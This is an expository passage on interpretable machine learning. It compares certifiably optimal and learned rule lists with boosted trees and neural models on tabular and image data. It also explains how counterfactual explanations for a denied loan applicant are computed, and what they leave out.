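- If 100 training cases have identical features and 30 of them have the minority label, every list gets at least 30 wrong. CORELS can add such errors to the bound before any rule captures the cases. Rivest's algorithm would have halted on them.

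When no prefixes are left to examine, the completed search proves that the best list found is optimal. In Angelino and colleagues' experiments, with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and needed up to about ten minutes to prove that nothing was better. The search can take much longer on other data. In a results table covering 22 datasets, Xu and colleagues mark CORELS as timed out after 24 hours on seven, although they give the number as six in the text.

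The certificate proves that a list is optimal only among lists made from the mined conditions, so a list with a longer, unmined conjunction might do better. (Leaving out conditions that hold for less than a share λ of the data is safe, because no optimal list could use them.) The features must also be yes-or-no before the search begins. Someone had to choose age bands such as "18 to 20" for the Broward County data, and CORELS cannot move the cutoff to 22 even if that would work better. The list is optimal for a particular λ and for the training data, so another list may make fewer errors on new defendants. The objective also gives the same weight to wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend and wrongly predicting that they won't.

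A certified optimum also shows how far other methods fall short. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cite work on optimal decision trees in which greedy methods were often optimal or nearly so, and they doubt that better search will consistently beat simple greedy baselines.

Large datasets slow down every step, because computing a list's error means checking it against all the cases. SamRuLe, which Pellegrina and Vandin presented at the KDD conference in 2024, searches on a random sample instead. According to Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, it comes with guarantees on how close the result is to the list learned from all the data. Such guarantees are possible because the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible lists. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 41,000 cases is enough to estimate the errors of all 9.0 billion five-rule lists, under every possible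 combination of outputs, to within two percentage points with 99% probability. The same sample size is enough whether the lender has a hundred thousand records or ten million.

### Falling rule lists and falling trees

A doctor may care more about quickly finding the patients in most danger than about the total number of errors. In a falling rule list, each rule gives a probability of the outcome, and these probabilities decrease down the list, so the first few rules identify the people at highest risk.

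If the lender denies everyone above a certain level of risk, a falling list for the risk of default must put all its "deny" rules first. The loan list denies, approves twice and then denies again, so it cannot be a falling list, because the risk would have to rise at the end. The equivalent list given earlier has the required order, with three "deny" rules followed by "approve" for everyone else.

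This restriction reduces what falling lists can express. With all the denials at the top, the lender denies an applicant exactly when at least one of those rules' conditions holds, so a DNF formula describes the denials. If a cut-off divides high from low risk, a falling list with at most k literals per rule can therefore express only the divisions that k-DNF can. It can't alternate "yes" and "no" rules, which kept the list for comparing two binary numbers short.

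The constraint also makes learning harder. The proof that each rule in an optimal list captures at least a share λ of the data works by deleting a rule. In a falling list, the deleted rule's cases would pass to later rules, whose risks might then no longer decrease. Angelino and colleagues note that even their basic support bounds fail for falling lists. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier learning methods, neither of which guarantees an optimal list. Wang and Rudin (2015) used Bayesian sampling. Chen and Rudin (2018) repeatedly built lists by choosing at random among mined rules that satisfied certain bounds, and kept the best list after a fixed number of attempts.

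Babbar and colleagues extend the idea to trees. Along any path through a falling tree, leaves that branch off closer to the root must have higher risks. Their objective is the share of errors plus a penalty μ for every point where both branches lead to further tests. A tree with no such points is a rule list, so a large μ pushes the result towards a list and a small one allows more branching. Each test uses a single feature, and branches can combine tests, so the method doesn't need rules mined in advance.

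The GRAVITree algorithm uses the falling constraint to shorten its search. Suppose the last leaf on a path has a risk of 40%, and a proposed split would create a group in which 50% have the outcome. However the algorithm divides that group, at least one of its leaves will have a risk of 50% or more. The split would break the constraint, so GRAVITree skips it. Among falling trees that meet set limits on depth and leaf size, the algorithm returns all those whose objective is within a chosen margin of the best. A doctor can then choose among models that perform about equally well.

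### Making the rules smooth

NeuRules avoids the zero gradient by training a smooth version of a rule list and converting it into an ordinary one. Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Neuro-Symbolic Rule Lists* (2024).

A condition such as "x is between a and b" becomes

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t)),

where t is a "temperature" that controls how gradual the change is. Take the condition "income at least 40,000", which has no upper limit, and an applicant who earns 41,000. Measured in thousands and with t = 5, the condition is true to degree 0.55. If the threshold moves to 42,000, the degree falls to 0.45. Training can therefore detect the effect of moving the threshold. With t = 0.1, the two values are almost exactly 1 and 0, as for an ordinary threshold.

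For the conjunction, NeuRules uses a weighted harmonic mean of the conditions' degrees of truth. With equal weights, degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, much closer to "false" than the ordinary average of 0.5. Every rule starts with a condition on each feature, and training can remove a condition by reducing its weight to zero. The plain harmonic mean makes this difficult. If one condition is completely false, the whole conjunction is zero and so are the gradients, and training gets no signal that the condition should go. Xu and colleagues add a small constant that keeps the value slightly above zero. Without it, their rules became longer and the average F1 score fell by 0.35. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the cases a model flags are correct with how many of the relevant cases it finds.)

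Each rule has a priority number that determines its place in the order. If two rules fire with priorities 4 and 3, the smooth model gives them shares of the decision in proportion to e^(4/t) and e^(3/t). At t = 1 the first rule gets 73%, and at t = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. Random noise in these shares during training means that lower-priority rules can improve too. An earlier system, *RL-Net* (Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen, 2023), keeps the order of its rules fixed and needs features already divided into bands. When Xu and colleagues froze the priorities in NeuRules, the average F1 fell by 0.05, and banding the features in advance lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04.

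NeuRules lowers its temperatures during training. At the end, it fixes the thresholds, keeps the conditions with positive weights and sorts the rules by priority. The user has to set the number of rules in advance, because adding or removing a rule is a discrete step with no gradient. Training also penalises rules that fire too rarely or too often, and the user sets both limits.

It is unclear how well this works compared with older rule learners. Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules against eight other methods on 22 datasets with a limit of ten rules, and it had the best average F1, at 0.79. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran it on 42 other datasets, it scored slightly below RIPPER and nearly three points below CLASSY on a 100-point F1 scale that counts every class equally. It ranked above both on a third collection, of 38 tasks, but those tasks were scored on predicted probabilities,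 which put CLASSY and RIPPER at a disadvantage because they supplied only classes.

### When the soft model becomes a crisp list

Converting a smooth model into a list can change its decisions. Suppose positive scores mean "deny" and negative scores mean "approve". For some applicant, rule A has 55% of the weight and a score of +1, and rule B has 45% and a score of −4. The smooth model's score is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25, so the decision is "approve". In the finished list, rule A comes first and alone determines the decision, which becomes "deny". Training didn't correct rule A because the combined score already gave the right answer.

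Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured this gap in FLARE, their own rule learner. FLARE is not a rule list, since every rule adds points to a total according to how far it holds, but it also has to make discrete choices of conditions. Its normal training computes each prediction with discrete choices, as the finished model does, and uses a smooth version only for the gradients. They compared this with training a smooth mixture of conditions throughout and picking the discrete ones at the end. The second approach scored 8.4 F1 points lower on average across the 42 datasets in one configuration and 7.8 lower in another. It also did worse than leaving the conditions at their random starting values and learning only the points each rule adds.

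A further experiment suggests that the problem is the sudden change at the end, not smoothness itself. A version of FLARE that also trained on smooth mixtures, but gradually lowered the temperature until the choices were almost discrete, did slightly better than the normal training. NeuRules already lowers its temperatures this way. Switching it to FLARE's approach made no significant difference on the 42 datasets and reduced its score on the other collection by more than three points.

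Gradients find useful conditions. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took the rules that RL-Net had learned, dropped their order and used them as features in a logistic regression. The learned rules scored 14 points higher than random rules of the same size. But a good score doesn't show that training found the right rules. On four artificial tasks where each class was a known conjunction, one version of FLARE classified everything correctly whether or not it searched for conditions. Its rules included 90% of the true conjunctions with the search, but only 42% without it.

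## What rule lists lose against differentiable models

The loan list has only yes-or-no features, but most loan applications also contain numbers. A rule list handles a number by comparing it with thresholds. For example, the rule "if income is at least 40,000 and age is below 30, approve" covers a rectangle on a chart of income against age. With more features, the rectangle becomes a box. A rule decides only the cases that no earlier rule has matched, so its region may be a box with pieces missing. Either way, the region's sides are parallel to the axes, and every case inside it gets the same output.

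Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) argue in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that rule lists, trees and linear models are readable only because they are so restricted in what they can express. They contrast these models with neural networks, which can approximate any continuous function over a closed and bounded range of inputs. A rule list with enough small boxes can also approximate almost any boundary, but few people could read a list that long. How much accuracy a short list loses therefore depends on how many boxes the pattern in the data needs.

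### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a lender should approve an applicant whenever their spare income, x₁, exceeds the repayment, x₂. Both range from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary between approval and rejection is the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

A list with m rules can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. For each i from 1 to m, it has the rule "if x₁ is at least i/(m + 1) and x₂ is below i/(m + 1), approve". The default is "deny".

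Every approval is correct, because x₁ is at or above a step and x₂ is below it. The list wrongly denies an applicant when x₁ is greater than x₂ but no step separates them. These applicants fill m + 1 triangles along the diagonal, each with two sides of length 1/(m + 1). The total error is

(m + 1) × 1/(2(m + 1)²) = 1/(2(m + 1)).

A rule list with nine rules has an error of 5%, and one with 49 rules has an error of 1%. A single linear unit, "approve if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 0", makes no errors.

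This staircase is not the best possible, because all its steps lie on one side of the diagonal. Steps that straddle the diagonal have a lower error. With one rule, for example, "if x₁ is at least 1/3 and x₂ is below 2/3, approve" has an error of 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the first construction. In general, m straddling steps misclassify 2m + 1 right triangles with legs of 1/(2m + 1), so the error is 1/(2(2m + 1)). That is 2.6% for nine rules and 0.5% for 49.

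No list with at most two literals per rule can have a lower error. Its m rules contain at most 2m thresholds, which cut the diagonal into at most 2m + 1 pieces. Each piece is the diagonal of a small square that no threshold crosses, so everyone in that square gets the same output, which is wrong for half of them. The total error is smallest when the pieces are equally long, which gives the formula above. A longer rule can use up to four thresholds, two per feature, so by the same argument m such rules have an error of at least 1/(8m + 2).

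The lender can avoid the problem by adding the difference x₁ − x₂ as a feature. The list then needs only the rule "if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 0, approve" and a default. Lenders already use combined features, such as the ratio of debt to income. But someone has to think of the right combination, whereas gradient descent can find suitable weights from the data. Twenty numerical features have 190 pairwise differences, and sums, ratios and unequal weights add many more candidates.

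### Many small effects

Only one rule decides each case in a rule list. If ten facts about an applicant each raise the risk slightly, a linear model adds them up, but a list needs a rule for every combination serious enough to justify denial. The majority function is the extreme case, since it needs millions of rules for 25 features.

An experiment by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggests how much performance rules lose when they are applied as an ordered list. The rules that RL-Net had learned averaged an F1 score of 63.5 out of 100 across 42 datasets as ordered lists, and 66.6 as features in a logistic regression, where every rule that fires contributes to the prediction. The regression scored more than half a point higher on 31 datasets and more than half a point lower on none. Some of the gain may have come from the extra weight the regression gave to rare classes, which tends to raise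 this score.

They also built 30 random trees and used logistic regression to learn a weight for each leaf. This model scored 72.2, even though nobody had searched for good conditions. It has up to 960 leaves, so nobody would want to read it, but it shows how well weak rules can predict when their effects add up.

A decision may still depend mostly on a few rules. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez limited FLARE to the ten largest contributions to each decision, the average score fell by about one point. With only the five largest, it fell by more than three points. Most of the loss in the ten-rule test came from tasks with several classes. On two-class tasks, such as approving or denying a loan, the loss was only 0.3 points.

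### Graded outputs

An applicant's chance of repaying usually changes gradually with income. The probability given by logistic regression does too, but a plain rule list gives the same answer to everyone who meets a rule, even if they barely meet it.

Giving each rule its own probability restores part of what a rule list loses. Suppose the chance of repayment rises evenly from 50% at an income of 20,000 to 90% at 60,000, and that borrowers are spread evenly over this range. A list could give 85% for incomes of at least 50,000, then 75% for at least 40,000, 65% for at least 30,000, and 55% by default. Each estimate is within five percentage points of the true chance. But when a borrower's income rises from 39,999 to 40,000, the estimate jumps from 65% to 75%, and the list can't rank two borrowers in the same band.

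Approximating a smooth function with a rule list gets harder as features are added. Dividing each of five features into four bands gives 1,024 combinations, while logistic regression needs only five weights and a constant. A list with ten rules and a default can give at most eleven different probabilities.

Eight of the 38 classification tasks in the TabArena benchmark are scored by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct class. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's results, the average log-loss was 0.267 for CatBoost, 0.396 for logistic regression, 0.462 for NeuRules and 1.769 for RL-Net. (CatBoost is a program for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.) These values correspond to typical probabilities for the correct class of about 77%, 67%, 63% and 17%. Log-loss penalizes confident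 mistakes heavily, so a rule list that often gives the correct class can still score badly.

### Features learned from pixels and words

Photographs and text are harder still for a rule list, because their raw features mean little on their own. A rule can test whether one pixel is dark, but moving the camera slightly could change the answer. A neural network learns useful features in its early layers and a classifier in its last layer, and gradient descent trains them together. An ordinary rule list can't replace that last layer during training, because it would give the early layers no gradient to learn from.

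Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared rules with neural networks on collections of scientific papers linked by citations. The features were thousands of words, and FLARE's rules could also use the words of linked papers. A graph neural network, which learns how to combine each paper's features with those of its neighbours, was more accurate than FLARE by 5.1 points on the Cora collection, almost 14 on Citeseer and one on PubMed. The rules had only 120 labelled papers to learn from on Citeseer, which may partly explain the large gap there.

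### Sharp exceptions

Rule lists have the advantage when a decision depends on a clear exception. Suppose a lender discovers that fraudsters used branch 17 during March and wants to deny every application made there that month. It can put "if branch 17 and March, deny" at the top of the list, which changes the output only for applications that meet both conditions.

A linear model with separate weights for the branch and the month can't make the same change. The penalty for branch 17 must be small enough that borderline applicants there still pass in April, and the penalty for March must be small enough that they still pass at other branches, so the two together can't outweigh a strong application. A neural network can represent the exception, but it needs enough examples to learn it, and retraining could change other decisions.

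A learned list may miss the exception too. CORELS doesn't add a rule that corrects too few past cases, so someone might have to write a rule for the exception by hand.

Angelino and colleagues found that short rule lists did better than a simple points system at predicting which police stops would turn up a weapon. They used records of 325,800 stops in which New York police frisked or searched someone they suspected of having a weapon. The police found one in only about 3% of these stops. The points system, which Goel and colleagues had proposed for deciding whom to search, gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity. Lists of roughly three to five rules identified at least 40% of the stops with weapons on average, while selecting well under a quarter of all stops. With a threshold of one point, the points system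 identified about as many as the best of the lists, but selected more than 30% of all stops. With higher thresholds, it identified less than a quarter of the stops with weapons. But Goel and colleagues had cut their model down to three features and rounded its weights, so the comparison doesn't show that lists would beat a full linear model.

### The COMPAS comparison

The best-known claim that rule lists can match complex models comes from the Broward County data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues compared it with CORELS on the records of 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years.

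They split the data into ten parts and tested lists on each part after training on the other nine. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Always predicting that a person would not reoffend would have been right for about 54%.

In seven of the ten runs, the best list had three rules. Like the Broward County list shown earlier, it used only age, sex and prior offences, but its second rule covered people aged 21 or 22 instead of 21 to 23. The lists from the other three runs had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

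In a separate run, CORELS could also use race, but none of the optimal lists did. Even so, both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. A possible reason can be seen in the lists, which use age and criminal history. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and have longer records. Angelino and colleagues claim only that the fairness of a transparent model is easier to debate, not that their lists are fair.

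They also compared CORELS with eight other algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and boosting, and found no significant differences in accuracy. This was a weak test of what complex models can do. Seven of the algorithms ran with default settings, and none was a neural network. The competing models also received age and priors in bands, which removed any finer patterns they might have used. Each test covered only 692 people, so chance would typically move the measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and a real difference of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

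### Broader tests since then

The 2026 comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez covers far more data. Its 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection, have between 500 and about 67,600 rows each, and the TabArena tasks have up to 100,000 training rows. On CC18, all methods had the same tuning budget.

The table shows some of their results, with F1 out of 100. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

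| Method | How it reaches a decision | F1 on CC18 | AUC on TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | first rule that fires | 65.8 | 0.739 |
| CORELS | first rule that fires | 65.9 | 0.613 |
| RL-Net | first rule that fires | 65.9 | 0.692 |
| CLASSY | first rule that fires | 68.6 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression | weighted sum of features | 73.7 | 0.817 |
| FLARE, small version | sum over about 33 rules | 74.0 | 0.794 |
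| FLARE, full version | sum over up to 960 rules | 77.7 | 0.825 |
| Random forest | vote of many trees | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| EBM | sum of curves for features and pairs | 77.9 | 0.844 |
| CatBoost | sum of many trees | 78.8 | 0.850 |

On CC18, the four rule-list learners score 10 to 13 F1 points below CatBoost and 5 to 8 below logistic regression. The gap in ordinary accuracy may be smaller, because F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. AUC especially penalizes CORELS and CLASSY, which supplied no probabilities. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez were also testing their own method against the other rule learners, but had no obvious reason to favour CatBoost.

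The higher-scoring methods in the table all combine many pieces of evidence, while a rule list bases each prediction on one rule. The results suggest that thresholds aren't the main weakness of rule lists. CatBoost's trees also divide the data into boxes using thresholds that aren't differentiable, and NeuRules and RL-Net do no better than CORELS even though they use gradient descent.

Requiring a single chain of rules tends to reduce accuracy, even among simple models. Babbar and colleagues ran their GRAVITree algorithm on 21 datasets, once with branching allowed and once with a penalty so high that it produced only falling rule lists. The trees had a lower average error on 18 datasets and the lists on two, with one tie. The median difference was about two percentage points, but some gaps were much larger. On the Adult income data, the lists were wrong for 29.0% of cases and the trees for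 20.4%. However, the lists usually needed fewer tests to reach a decision on positive cases.

These figures probably overstate what rule lists lose in general. GRAVITree's lists have one literal per rule and are ordered by falling risk, so a list with longer rules in any order could do better. Babbar and colleagues also averaged over all the near-optimal models they found, so the figures don't describe the single best list.

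Neural networks have improved on tabular data, where researchers used to debate whether they could beat boosted trees. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICLv2, now often do so on small and medium datasets. These models are trained in advance, then take a new table of labelled cases as input and make predictions without changing their parameters. If they also beat boosted trees on a lender's data, comparing a rule list only with boosted trees will underestimate how much accuracy the list gives up.

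### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict for data with meaningful features, such as criminal or credit records. Because a dataset is finite, many different models may be almost equally accurate on it. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it is likely to include at least one simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee that such a model exists, but it gives a lender a reason to look for one before using a black box.

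Babbar and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because GRAVITree returns all the near-optimal falling trees. On the COMPAS data, it found about 1,250 near-optimal trees on average, or about 155 lists with branching ruled out. On a set of credit records from FICO, it found about 540 trees. But on nine of the 21 datasets, it found only one.

The largest sets came from noisy data, where even good models were wrong in about 30% of cases. This fits theoretical work, cited by Babbar and colleagues, proving that competitive simple models exist for noisy tables. When chance strongly affects outcomes, a complex model has less reliable detail to learn. But part of the pattern comes from the method. A model counted as near-optimal if its objective was within a fixed percentage of the lowest, so datasets with more errors had a wider margin. The counts also include only simple models, so they can't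 show whether any of these matches a complex one.

The broader comparison does test that, and short rule lists usually fall well behind. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument that a good simple model often exists, because current algorithms may fail to find it. The model also doesn't have to be a rule list. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a curve for each feature and a small chart for some pairs of features. A person can inspect each curve and chart, and EBM scored within a point of CatBoost on CC18.

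Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that no explainable method matches the best boosted trees. Whether this holds depends on which boosted trees are compared. In their TabArena results, EBM's average rank is clearly worse than CatBoost's but slightly better than those of XGBoost and LightGBM, two other widely used boosting programs. It also depends on what counts as explainable. EBM may need dozens of charts, and the full version of FLARE can have 960 rules. The small version has about 33 short rules and scores nearly five points below CatBoost.

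Rudin's case is therefore strongest for the kinds of data she had in mind. On the FICO records and two sets of recidivism data, Babbar and colleagues' lists were only 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate than their trees. On other data, a short list can be much less accurate. Even a loss of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions for every 100,000 applicants. A lender can only measure the loss by training a strong complex model on the same data and comparing the two.

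### Sending hard cases to a complex model

A lender can use different models for different applicants. In a hybrid model, some rules approve or deny an application, and others refer it to a black box. Coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide without the black box.

Several groups have built hybrids with rule lists, and Schwartz and colleagues extend the idea to trees. One of their methods trains an ordinary tree, then chooses which leaves should refer their cases to a black box. Each referral adds a penalty of λ to the error count. Suppose a leaf covers 100 past applicants and gets 20 wrong, while the black box gets eight of the 100 wrong. With λ = 0.05, the total for referring them is 8 + 100 × 0.05 = 13, which is less than 20, so the leaf becomes a referral. With λ = 0.15, the total is 23, so the method keeps the leaf's prediction.

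On 15 real datasets, the exact search algorithm produced hybrids with an average accuracy of 86.1% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of the training cases, 85.4% when it had to decide at least half, and 84.1% when it had to decide at least three quarters. The simpler method, which adds referrals after training, did almost as well. Schwartz and colleagues give a theoretical reason that also applies to rule lists. If a model is already close to the best of its kind and the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, adding referrals after training gives an error at most 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the best hybrid with the same coverage. A lender could therefore keep its current list and change only its weakest rules, so that they refer cases to the black box.

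A referred applicant can still see which rule sent the case to the black box, and everyone else who met that rule was also referred. But the rule doesn't explain the final decision, so hybrids leave the lender without a readable reason in the cases where simple rules worked worst.

### Rules over named concepts

Rules can work with photographs if another model first turns the pixels into meaningful features. In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage is usually a neural network that predicts concepts, such as the shape of a bird's bill or the colour of its wings. The second stage, which can be a rule list, predicts the species from those concepts.

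Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared rule lists with other models on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 112 concepts and 200 species. When trained on the correct concepts, logistic regression had an F1 score of 45.5 and FLARE 44.3, but NeuRules reached only 19.3 and RL-Net 3.3. A rule list needs at least 199 rules and a default to be able to predict all 200 species. The rule lists did much better with fewer classes. On Derm7pt, which has 12 concepts and five groups of skin conditions, NeuRules and RL-Net both scored about 34, compared with 39.5 for logistic regression.

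Schwartz and colleagues combined concepts with referrals on the same bird photographs. Their tree applied at most eight yes-or-no tests to the concepts and referred difficult cases to an image network. With these referrals, it matched the accuracy of a standard concept model, whose second stage is a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of the cases without referral. For those cases, the path through the tree fully explains how the concepts led to the species, but not how the first network recognised the concepts.

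People defined the concepts in these datasets, but for a new task a language model could propose them. Given the names of the classes, it can list visible features that might distinguish them, such as "webbed feet". A model trained on pictures and captions then scores each photograph for each feature, and thresholds turn the scores into literals for a rule list. The same approach could work for text, with concepts such as "mentions a recent job loss" for a loan applicant's letter.

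This saves people from defining and labelling concepts, but it also removes a check on whether the features mean what their names suggest. If the scoring model has learned to give a high score for "webbed feet" whenever it detects water, the rule "if webbed feet, duck" will be easy to read but misleading. The results on CUB and Derm7pt can't show how often this happens, because people had labelled the concepts in those datasets. Anyone relying on the rules would first need to compare the scores with a sample of labelled photographs.

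## Counterfactual explanations: how they are found and what they leave out

A lender that chooses a complex model for its accuracy still has to explain its refusals. It finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for an input that resembles the applicant's but gets the opposite decision.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Logistic regression is simple enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose the lender scores applicants on two features:

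score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt − 1.2

Income is in units of 10,000 and debt is in tenths of income. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0. Dana earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, which is 40% of her income, so her features are (3, 4). Her score is 2.4 − 2.0 − 1.2 = −0.8, so the lender turns her down.

The method of Wachter and colleagues works like training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an applicant x, it looks for an input x′ that minimises

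λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The squared term penalises missing the target, and the distance penalises moving away from the applicant's actual features. The number λ sets how much a miss costs compared with a move.

For Dana, f can be the score, with y′ = 0, λ = 1 and d the squared straight-line distance. The search starts at her own features, where the gradient of the distance term is zero. The gradient of the other term is 2 × (−0.8) × (0.8, −0.5) = (−1.28, 0.80). A step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction raises income by 0.128 and lowers debt by 0.08, which improves the score from −0.80 to −0.66. As x′ moves further from Dana, the gradient of the distance term grows, and the search settles where the two gradients cancel.

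With λ = 1, that point scores −0.42, which is still a denial. With λ = 10 the score is −0.08, and with λ = 100 it is −0.009. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target. In Dana's case the search always stops slightly short of approval, so a careful lender would set the target a little above 0.

The loss for this linear model has a single minimum, but the loss for a neural network can have many local minima. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and keep the best result. They suggest that the other minima can serve as additional explanations.

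A rule list needs a different kind of search because its output does not change smoothly with the features. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, point to general-purpose optimisers, such as Nelder–Mead, that use only the model's outputs. They also note that for many standard models, given access to the model itself, the search reduces to a convex program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

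### Three answers for one applicant

Dana could reach the boundary by raising her income by 1.0, by cutting her debt by 1.6, or by doing some of each. Which of these is "closest" depends on how the lender measures distance:

| Change | Dana's new figures | Straight-line distance | Manhattan distance | Manhattan distance, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1.0 | 40,000, debt 40% | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
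| Debt −1.6 | 30,000, debt 24% | 1.60 | 1.60 | **0.80** |
| Income +0.72, debt −0.45 | 37,200, debt 35.5% | **0.85** | 1.17 | 0.94 |

Manhattan distance adds up the changes in each feature. The last column divides each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, here assumed to be 10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for debt. Each measure picks a different change, so Dana would get three different explanations of the same decision.

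Even the units of income affect which change is closest. If the lender records income in thousands and the income weight becomes 0.08, the model makes exactly the same decisions. But the closest change by straight-line distance is now to raise income by only 250 and cut debt by 15.6 percentage points, because a change of 1,000 in income now adds as much to the distance as a change of 10,000 did before.

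Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The answers for two students with below-average predictions were:

| Distance | Black student, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0 | White student, GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 |
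|---|---|---|
| Squared straight-line | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 |
| The same, adjusted for spread | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 |
| Manhattan, adjusted for spread | LSAT 33.5, white | LSAT 34.9 |

GPA varies over a much smaller range than the exam score, so without an adjustment the search tends to change GPA, and it produced impossible grades. Wachter and colleagues suggest the measure in the last row as a default, to be refined for each task. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of typical distance from the median that a few extreme values hardly affect.

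### Ruling out useless advice

Minimizing Manhattan distance also tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand. If the model is linear, the smallest change by this measure alters only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. Minimizing straight-line distance usually spreads small changes over all the features.

But a short explanation can be impossible to act on. In the first version of the law school experiment, the search gave race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the only codes were 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each code and keeping the closer answer, but students still could not act on an explanation that changed their race.

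*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) describes systems that accept explicit constraints. The lender can cap income at some maximum, keep gender fixed or allow age only to increase. Constraints can also link features. For example, a counterfactual that gives the applicant a higher degree must add at least four years to their age. The system then takes the inputs that meet all the constraints and ranks them by distance from the applicant.

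Dana's features are also linked, since her debt ratio depends on her income. The explanation "with an income of 40,000, we would have approved you" keeps her debt at 40% of her income, so it describes someone who owes 16,000. If Dana earned more and still owed 12,000, her debt ratio would fall, and she would qualify at an income of about 35,900. The counterfactual is correct about the model, but it overstates the raise she needs by about 4,100.

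Wachter and colleagues chose not to model such links. They argue that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that one important use of counterfactuals, finding errors in the data, doesn't need them. If Dana already earns 42,000, the explanation would show her that the lender has the wrong income on file, and an error in one record needn't affect the others. The links matter much more when the explanation is used as advice about the future.

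A counterfactual can satisfy every stated constraint and still be unlike any past applicant. Artelt and colleagues describe a method that estimates how common each combination of features is among cases with the desired output, and accepts a counterfactual only if this density is at least some threshold δ. For example, if hardly any approved applicants earn 30,000 and owe 24%, the method rejects that counterfactual and searches further from the original input. Modelling the density as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters keeps the problem easy to solve. Artelt and colleagues call the accepted counterfactuals "plausible", while Geng and colleagues use that word for limits on how a person's features may change. A drawback of the density requirement is that the applicant may have to make a larger change to resemble typical borrowers.

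A lender could also offer several counterfactuals and let Dana choose. If the search just returned the three closest inputs, they might be incomes of 40,000, 40,001 and 40,002, which give her little to choose between. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) uses DiCE, a program that searches for k counterfactuals together. DiCE minimizes the average of their misses, plus λ₁ times their average distance from the applicant, minus λ₂ times a measure of how much they differ from one another. A larger λ₁ keeps them close to the applicant, and a larger λ₂ spreads them out.

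Diverse counterfactuals aren't necessarily useful. Aïvodji and colleagues show two for a woman of 33 with an associate degree, whom a model predicted to earn at most $50,000 a year. One gives her a doctorate, capital gains of $33,703 and one hour less work a week. The other gives her a white-collar job, capital gains of $99,985 and capital losses of $4,333. Neither changes her age, so the doctorate would break the rule about adding four years. The requirements also conflict, because every constraint removes answers that might have been closer or more varied.

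### What one counterfactual conveys

A lender can verify the explanation "With an income of 40,000 and everything else the same, we would have approved you" by running the model once on the changed input. If the output is "approve", the explanation is exactly true of the model at that point. This holds for any classifier, whether or not the applicant can see the model.

The counterfactual doesn't guarantee that Dana would also be approved with an income of 45,000. She would be under this model, because its score always rises with income, but a neural network might approve her at 40,000 and deny her at 45,000. The counterfactual also doesn't show whether the model makes sense. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "You wouldn't trust her if she had another star sign" correctly explains the belief, even though the belief is silly.

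One point also leaves most of the boundary unknown. Dana's boundary is the line

income = 1.5 + 0.625 × debt,

and the answer (4, 4) gives her a single point on it. She learns nothing about what a smaller debt would be worth, and many other lines pass through the same point. The lender knows all the points and decides which one she sees.

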